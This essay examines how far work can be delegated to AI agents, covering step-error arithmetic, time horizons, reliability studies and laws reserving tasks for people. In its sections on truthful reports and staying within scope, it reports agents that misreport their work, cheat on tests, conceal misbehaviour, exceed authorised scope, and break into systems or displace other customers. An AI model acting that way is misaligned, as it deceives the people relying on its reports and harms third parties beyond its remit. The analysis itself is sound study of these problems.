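Suppose a reconciliation takes 20 steps and a mistake at any of them spoils the result. If the agent gets each step right with probability *r*, independently of the others, its chance of finishing correctly is *r*²⁰. That chance is 82 per cent if *r* is 99 per cent, and 36 per cent if *r* is 95 per cent. To finish correctly 95 per cent of the time, the agent would need an *r* of 99.7 per cent.

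This calculation assumes that errors at each step are independent, but mistakes tend to cluster. The agent might make no errors on half of a firm's accounts, because they are tidy, and get each step right 90 per cent of the time on the other half. Its average is still 95 per cent per step, but it now gets 56 per cent of the reconciliations right, including all of the tidy ones and about 12 per cent of the rest. A bookkeeper who can tell the two kinds apart can delegate the tidy half to the agent.

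The same holds when an agent repeats a whole task. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, point out that repeated attempts share hidden circumstances, such as the difficulty of the task or the wording of the prompt. If *p* is the chance of success in given circumstances, the chance that *k* attempts all succeed is the average of *p*ᵏ, which is at least the average *p* raised to the *k*th power. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an example from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, where OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61 per cent of single attempts and on all of eight attempts 25 per cent of the time. With an independent 61 per cent chance on every attempt, it would have succeeded on all eight only 2 per cent of the time. The model was evidently dependable on some tasks but succeeded only occasionally on many others.

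An agent can also notice a mistake and repair it. If it repairs a share *g* of its mistakes, its chance of finishing *n* steps correctly rises to

[1 − (1 − *r*) · (1 − *g*)]ⁿ.

An agent that makes mistakes in 5 per cent of steps but fixes four out of five of them does as well over 20 steps as one that makes mistakes in 1 per cent of steps and fixes none.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such repairs in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The mistake that caused the failure came early, at a median of 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it. In one public example they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner",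 sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

A Claude model labelled the data for this study, and the sample contains only failed runs. Runs in which an agent repaired its mistake probably succeeded and were therefore left out, so the figures can't measure how often agents recover. They do suggest that when a long run fails, the agent often has the information it needs to save the run.

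### Horizons at higher success rates

A 50 per cent time horizon describes tasks that an agent fails half the time, and few delegators would accept that failure rate without checking the work. The 80 per cent horizon is several times shorter, but Kwa and colleagues found that on METR's tasks it doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50 per cent horizon.

Many tasks need a success rate above 80 per cent. Kwa and colleagues had too few data to measure horizons at 95 per cent with confidence, so any figure at that level depends on an assumption about how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. One option is to use their own curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler one, in which the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human work. The chance of success is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *t* is the length of the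 task and *h* is the agent's half-life. Under this assumption, an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

The two curves give these lengths for an imaginary agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours. The middle column assumes that the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth as long, within the range Kwa and colleagues found.

| Success rate required | METR's curve | Constant risk |
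|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 2.4 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 95% | 24 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 3.5 minutes | 10 minutes |

A delegator who needs a 99 per cent success rate could give this agent only a few minutes' work at a time, though the two curves' estimates of that limit differ by a factor of three.

According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that horizon curves can't support this, because they compare different tasks. For instance, if half of all tasks carried no risk and the other half carried a 50 per cent risk of failure in every hour, agents would complete 75 per cent of one-hour tasks and 62.5 per cent of two-hour tasks. The second hour would look safer than the first, even though the risk stays constant within each task.

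Zhao's alternative uses repeated attempts. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of risk. If both attempts succeed more often than that, the risk rises as the task goes on. Zhao found no clear evidence of declining risk for any model in METR's data. There was evidence of rising risk for five leading models in an older release of the data and for most leading models in the newer one, but the newer evidence disappeared when Zhao separated the tasks with measured human times from those with estimated ones.

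Knowing whether risk rises or falls within a task would be useful to a manager. If it rises, stopping the agent early for a check gains more than the half-life model predicts. If it falls, an agent that has got through the first hour will probably get through the second. Zhao's method rests on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and the same results could arise if the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time they take people. Settling the question would take experiments with the same task at several lengths.

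### Whether reliability has kept pace

The most direct study of this question is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took four aspects of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries:

- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with a reworded request or a failed tool;
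- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, which they use narrowly for how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

The researchers tested 15 models released over 24 months, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were. Accuracy rose a good deal over the period, but the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

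The single score doesn't show how uneven the progress was. Newer models' stated confidence matched their average success better, and they broke fewer rules. Consistency improved little, and many models still did worse when somebody reworded a request without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because they didn't want a good average to hide a rare disaster. That is a sensible reason, but the score therefore omits one of the areas where progress was clearest.

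Their measure of consistency also needs care, because it can stay flat while the number of tasks that an agent always gets right grows. For a task that an agent completes with probability *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks. An agent that always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four scores 1, while an agent with a 60 per cent chance at each task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04. A delegator would much prefer the first agent, which she can trust with six tasks. But an agent that fails everything also scores 1, and if a better model completes half of its attempts at tasks its predecessor always failed, consistency on those tasks falls from 1 to 0. For delegation, the number of tasks that an agent always gets right would be the better measure.

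Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, but they answer the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway by arguing that no current model is close to perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Their study used one harness for each benchmark, so a better harness might narrow the gap between capability and reliability.

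### Knowing when to ask

A delegator can work with an agent that makes mistakes if the agent flags doubtful results. Suppose an agent does 100 reconciliations and gets ten wrong. If it flags 20 as doubtful, including nine of the wrong ones, the bookkeeper can check those 20 and miss one error. If its flags are no better than chance, checking 20 finds two errors on average and misses eight, even though the agent's success rate is 90 per cent in both cases.

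Researchers call this ability *discrimination*. It differs from *calibration*, which is how closely stated confidence matches average success. An agent that gets 90 of 100 reconciliations right and states 90 per cent confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone choose which to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved in recent models, while discrimination had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

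An agent's willingness to ask questions also matters before the work starts. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from management research for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking. They argue that today's models comply with almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, and that an agent should question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. Too many questions would defeat the purpose of delegating, so the agent has to judge which doubts are worth an interruption.

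### Truthful reports and the scoring of cheating

When a delegator reads only the agent's summary, a false summary can make failed work look finished. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project that called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. A client would have had to open the 3D file to see this.

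The harness can produce a false report as well. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of one system and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

False success also distorts measurements of capability. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. The model's 50 per cent time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

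| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of capability. When a model cheats, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate what the model can do. The case for counting cheating as failure is stronger for delegation. A bookkeeper whose agent forces the balances to agree still has no reconciliation, and she is worse off than if the agent had said it couldn't do one. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore the closest of the three to what a delegator wants to know, although it still counts any cheating that METR failed to detect as success.

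METR also learned of cases in which the model concealed misbehaviour. It found some reassurance in the fact that OpenAI had detected and reported them, and warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might simply be better at hiding them. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

### Staying within scope

The Indian Express reports that an Australian man asked his agent to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent got round the gym's booking system, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed another customer who was ahead of him on the list. He had not authorised it to use any means necessary. The story rests on the man's own account, but it describes a familiar problem, in which an agent pursues a goal as stated, without the limits that nearly anybody would assume. A less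 capable agent would have done no harm because it would have failed to get round the booking system.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized work without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It was also better than before at finishing difficult work, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls laziness, which is when a model stops before the task is complete. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

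This is a clear case of capability and delegability moving in opposite directions. Persistence helps an agent complete a task when the obstacle is a broken tool, but leads it to act wrongly when the obstacle is a missing permission. A benchmark that scores only completion rewards persistence in both situations. OpenAI has not published the rates behind its decision, so outsiders can't judge how large the decline was. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company plans to keep the same base model for later versions and use training that rewards the right behaviour, which suggests that it considers the fault correctable.

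Conduct can also improve from one model to the next. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the released product's safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. But a score of zero on one test, which OpenAI designed after the break-in, doesn't establish that Astra stays within scope elsewhere. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

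### How much work people hand over

Capability benchmarks don't measure how much work people delegate, and the few attempts to measure it count different things. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They said they used Claude in about 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20 per cent of it. These are employees' estimates of their own work at the company that builds Claude, and the models have changed since.

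Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Leading work under supervision is less than full delegation, so the 26 per cent isn't directly comparable with the survey's 20 per cent.

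OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a person had to intervene in over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. A capability score might count all of these tasks as successes, but by this report's definitions most were partial delegation. The figure comes from OpenAI's own research work, where staff know the systems well and can step in easily.

The Remote Labor Index comes from outside the companies that build the models. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale Labs gave agents 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder puts the projects' combined value at $144,000. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which introduced the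 measure, reported that the best agents scored under 3 per cent.

| Model | Share of projects at professional standard |
|---|---|
| Best at launch, 2025 | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |

These are the latest published results, and they don't include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5. The rise is partly due to the stronger harnesses that the Center for AI Safety used for the three newest models. These included a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use.

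The agents were no less likely to succeed on those of these projects that took professionals longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. An automated judge was also a poor substitute for human judges. After its designers tuned it on older models, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the score human judges gave. This was partly because judging the work properly requires using professional software, which agents handle badly.

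Even high scores would not mean that agents could take over a freelancer's job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the tasks in this index and similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A real client may change the brief halfway through or leave out something important.

### Slow adoption, missing access or unreliable agents

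Someone who thinks that delegability follows capability can attribute much of this gap to slow adoption, because people take time to change how they work and firms take time to connect agents to their records. The Indian Express describes a study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, from July to October 2025. The tasks people handed over were mundane, such as editing documents and searching for products, and 55 per cent of the requests were for personal use. Stefano Puntoni, a professor of marketing at Wharton, expects people to delegate more as they gain experience and as agent features appear in products they already use.

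Slow adoption is a good explanation for low figures on what the public delegates. It explains the Anthropic survey less well, because those engineers had early access to the models and used them daily. It can't explain the Remote Labor Index results, because the researchers gave the agents every project, and each agent had the client's files, a computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours. Fable 5's work still fell below the professional's on 84 per cent of the projects. Missing information may account for some of the interventions at OpenAI, but no one can say how many unless the company reports why people stepped in.

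The expectation that better models will also be more reliable has more support. The 80 per cent horizon grew as fast as the 50 per cent one, newer models broke fewer rules in the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, and Mertens and colleagues found broad, gradual improvement across thousands of ordinary tasks. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 60 to 99 per cent, many worries about its consistency disappear. But a higher average success rate does not by itself change the kind of failures that remain, which may be silent or may affect things beyond the task. GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that conduct can get worse while the ability to finish work improves, so a delegator has to test the two separately for each new model.

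### Defects that follow a system from task to task

Some of these faults show up whatever task a system is given. A model that misreports its work in bookkeeping is likely to do the same in travel planning, whereas most delegators will never notice that a model can't transcribe music. Because faults of conduct can make many unrelated tasks less delegable at once, they are the best support for the view that delegability depends on the system. How much damage they do still depends on the task and the conditions.

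| Defect | Matters most | Matters least |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | A summary of contracts that nobody will reread | A proof that a program checks line by line |
| Going beyond scope | Work with access to payments or other people's accounts | Drafting text without any outside access |
| Inconsistent results | Refunds, where customers expect equal treatment | Brainstorming, where variety is useful |
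| Doubts raised in the wrong places | Large batches with spot checks | A single page that the delegator reads in full |
| Weakness at one skill | Jobs that need the skill | All other jobs |

Firms can contain some of these defects more easily than others. A firm can prevent an agent from misusing payments by withholding access to them, but then it can't delegate any task that needs them. No comparable restriction ensures that an agent's reports are true, so the firm has to inspect the work or find other evidence, such as a log that the agent can't edit.

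The developer of a general-purpose model is in a harder position than a firm with one use for it. GPT-6.1 Astra might have drafted letters as safely as its predecessor, but OpenAI planned to put it into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, where users would have chosen its tasks and what it could access. A firm that runs an agent on one kind of document, with no outside connections, can accept a model that would be unfit for general release.

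## Tasks that law or purpose reserves for people

Three kinds of task are the strongest candidates for ones that no improvement in AI makes delegable. Even if an agent never made a mistake, misreported its work or went beyond its scope, an auditor would still have to sign a company's audit report, because a legal rule requires a human. A local council would still have to answer for a child hurt in its care, because somebody has to bear the consequences of failure. An insulted friend would still want an apology from the person who insulted him, because it matters who performs the act.

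### What the legal texts reserve

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. None of this requires a person to make or approve each decision.

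The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation on EUR-Lex moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

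Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a bank's refusal of a mortgage. But the bank may let software decide if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, the article reserves only the appeal for a person, by letting the applicant demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the refusal.

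California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), and takes effect on 1 July 2027. As National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) explains, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

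National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If her file shows that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the flag as a reason to dismiss her. The requirement for human review doesn't cover hiring or promotion. A bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 would have covered nearly all employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026).

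Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, when an audit firm reports on a company's accounts, an individual called the senior statutory auditor must sign the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. That individual must be eligible to act as an auditor, which rules out software. But the Act doesn't specify who must compare the invoices with the ledger, and junior staff have long done much of that work.

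### Preparing the work and signing it

An agent could do some of the junior staff's work, such as testing the transactions, listing the discrepancies and drafting the report, while the auditor reviews the work and signs. Similarly, an agent could measure a shadow on a scan, compare it with last year's scan and draft the radiology report, while the radiologist still reads the images and signs.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño treat the radiology report as one task and keep it at L1 or L2 because only a licensed radiologist may finish it. That rating conflicts with their instruction to raters to ignore what the law allows. Rating the draft and the signature separately would remove the conflict and probably show that much of the preparation can be delegated.

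Some rules allow less delegation. California's AB 1979 lets hospitals and clinics use AI for advice but not to replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the state has also banned lawyers from delegating core work entirely to AI. A doctor who must exercise her own judgment has to examine the evidence and form an opinion, which takes longer than signing off on AI advice.

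A person can also sign without doing any of this. Suppose an agent is wrong about 5 per cent of the employees it recommends for dismissal. A reviewer who catches four out of five of these mistakes reduces the error rate to 1 per cent, while a reviewer who approves everything leaves it unchanged. In either case, the employer can show a human approval for every dismissal.

The law's wording and the courts will determine how far it prevents such empty approvals. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that the human reviewer must bring her own evidence. The rule seems weaker than that, since according to National Law Review she may use either the data behind the system's output or other information, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If a faulty time clock recorded absences that never happened, checking the output against the clock's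 data would only confirm the mistake. The law also does not define "primarily relies", so an employer might argue that its system was only one influence among several.

Article 22 of the GDPR has a similar weakness. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes automated processing as processing without human intervention. If this is read literally, a bank could avoid the rule by having a clerk click "approve" on every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

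*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a firm has appointed an overseer and installed a stop button. A study could insert known mistakes into the overseer's queue and measure the share she catches, which is *q* in the break-even rule.

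Catching mistakes takes time as well as skill. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* stresses that overseers need enough AI literacy, training and authority to question the system. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise, and argue that organisations need to know how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue. Even a competent reviewer who is given a thousand cases a day may have time to do little more than sign off on them.

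### Answering for the result

Even a signature given as a formality identifies someone whom a client can sue or a professional body can discipline. An AI system owns nothing, so it can't pay compensation, and it has no licence that could be revoked. But the law of negligence separates doing the work from being responsible for it, so a task with heavy responsibilities does not necessarily have to be done by a person.

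A person who takes care in choosing an independent contractor generally isn't liable if the contractor is negligent. A *non-delegable duty* is an exception. The person who owes the duty may, despite the name, hand the work to somebody else, but remains liable if that person does it carelessly.

The leading British case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl had suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the council, as the education authority, owed her a non-delegable duty, partly because pupils depend on their school for protection and have no control over whom it hires. The council could hire a contractor to teach and supervise the lesson, but would have to pay if the contractor's negligence caused the injury.

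Courts developed this duty for human contractors, and it is unclear how it would apply to an AI lifeguard. The council is liable if its contractor fails to take reasonable care, but an AI system can make a harmful mistake even when its developer and user were careful. A court would have to decide whether to judge the system as if it were a human lifeguard or consider only whether the people responsible for it were careless.

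Liability also gives the council a reason to delegate carefully. If it has to pay for injuries, it will want good evidence about the new lifeguard, human or artificial, before it dismisses the old one. In the break-even rule, the party that chose to delegate then bears the loss from a missed mistake, so it is less tempted to skip the check.

Legislators could make AI systems answerable to a limited extent. Companies cannot be imprisoned, but under the law they can own property, be fined and lose licences. A law could similarly require each AI system to have an insurance fund that compensates people it harms. Punishing an AI system would be harder, because fining the fund would deter mistakes only if it changed the behaviour of whoever builds or runs the system. As long as people use AI systems for their own ends, it makes sense to hold those people or their firms responsible, even if the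 systems are nearly perfect.

### When it matters who does it

An agent can draft an apology, but it can't apologise in place of someone who insulted a friend, because the friend wants that person to admit the wrong. The person's brother couldn't do it either, so the task is reserved for one particular person, not for humans in general. The same is true of a witness's testimony about what she saw, or a practice essay meant to help a student learn. A better system makes no difference in these cases, because the result is acceptable only if that particular person does the task.

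Personal care is less clear, because one nurse can usually replace another. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, offers an economic model in which some work of this kind stays human permanently. In the model, each task draws on two kinds of skill. Distributional skill comes from recorded knowledge, such as textbooks and case files. First-personal skill comes from living through situations, as when a teacher notices that a pupil has shut down. The output of a task is

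*q* = [(1 − α) · *k*^ρ + α · *f*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

Here *q* is output, *k* is the worker's distributional skill and *f* is their first-personal skill. The *first-personal weight* of the task, α, runs from 0 to 1, and σ measures how easily one skill can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a lot of one skill can make up for a lack of the other. Wong's example is a customer-service agent who needs little empathy if they answer the question correctly. If σ is below 1, the task needs both skills. A doctor who delivers a cancer diagnosis has to know the medicine and read the patient.

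Wong assumes that AI's first-personal skill is exactly zero, because a body of text can record what an experience produced but not the experience itself. AI's output is therefore zero on any task that needs both skills, however cheap computing becomes. Wong also assumes that either a human or an AI does each task alone, so if AI drafts the notes and the doctor sees the patient, those are two tasks.

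The permanence of the human tasks depends on the assumption that AI's first-personal skill stays at zero, or at least very low. If α and σ are both 0.5, the formula becomes

*q* = 2 / (1/*k* + 1/*f*).

A person with a level of 1 in both skills produces 1. An AI with no first-personal skill produces nothing, even if its distributional skill is a million. But an AI with a distributional skill of 5 and a first-personal skill of 0.6 produces 2 / (0.2 + 1.67), or 1.07, which is more than the person produces.

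AI might well acquire a partial substitute for first-personal skill. Recorded lessons show how good teachers respond to a silent pupil and what happens next, and a system could also learn from its own conversations. Wong may be right that no record contains the teacher's experience, but the pupil needs a good response. Experiments are needed to find out whether giving one requires that experience, but the answer is already built into the model as an assumption.

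Wong supports the theory with the experiment on consultants, in which GPT-4 made people worse at a problem that combined an interview with company data. One model's failure at one problem in 2023 is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Wong also argues that ordinary benchmarks can't measure first-personal work, because nobody can specify the correct output in advance. This makes the theory hard to refute, since a defender could dismiss any success by AI by attributing it to the distributional part.

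The model is more persuasive as a criticism of exposure scores. Wong built an index of relational work, such as caring, negotiating and instructing, for 746 occupations. The exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues had almost no relation to this index once Wong allowed for how much thinking each occupation requires. These scores put nurses and teachers in the same high-exposure group as office clerks and bookkeepers. The amount of work that is protected under the model is much less certain. Wong's main simulation assumes that half of all tasks need both skills, but Wong notes that other measures put the share between 15 and 35 per cent.

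Wong's model is about what AI can produce, so it doesn't address whether people would still want a human if AI did the work equally well. An experiment published in 2024 by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak came closer to testing this. People who had described a difficult situation felt more heard after a reply written by AI than after one written by a person, but they felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. Some of the value of a sympathetic reply therefore seems to depend on who wrote it, regardless of how good the wording is.

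The experiment used short written replies, so it is weak evidence about months of nursing care, and people's reaction to the label may weaken as they get used to AI. Lubars and Tan's respondents also wanted little AI involvement in bedtime stories, but they may have doubted that a machine would read well. Preferences for human care may depend on the task as well. A patient might want a nurse's company but prefer a machine's help with washing, for privacy. She might also choose a machine's help at three in the morning if the nurse would not come until nine.

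### Which reservations would outlast a better system

For each case, the table shows what a person must do, what an agent could do, and what would have to change before the person could delegate the rest.

| Case | Reserved for a person | Open to an agent | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight under Article 14 | Watching the system and intervening | Producing the output | The law |
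| Decisions under Article 22 | The decision, or in some cases only the appeal | Preparing the case, or deciding it under an exception | The law |
| Dismissal in California | Corroborating the system's output | Gathering and analysing the records | The law |
| Audit report | Signing, after a review | Testing transactions and drafting | The law |
| Non-delegable duty | Answering for negligence | The work itself | The law |
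| Personal care | Whatever the patient wants from a human | Everything else the system can do well | The patient's wishes |
| Apology, testimony or practice essay | The act itself | Drafting an apology, or giving the student feedback | Nothing would be enough |

The legal reservations apply to every present system, regardless of quality, but they vary by country and year. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These generally allow significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, but keep tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. A lender could therefore use the same system for the same loan decision in London and Paris and face different rules. In the relation D(*t*, *s*, *c*), such a rule is one of the conditions.

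Better evidence about systems can lead to looser rules. California used to require a human driver in every self-driving car being tested, but since 2018 companies have been able to apply for permits to run cars without one. Rules also change for other reasons. The EU postponed Article 14 because its standards and authorities weren't ready, and California's 2026 law is narrower than the vetoed bill because the governor objected to how much the bill's notices would burden businesses.

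If AI audits proved more accurate than human ones, legislators might drop the requirement for an auditor's signature, as happened with the requirement for a safety driver, and accept a certified system backed by an insured firm. Greater accuracy would not let a program apologise in somebody else's place, but acts of this kind make up only a small part of paid work.
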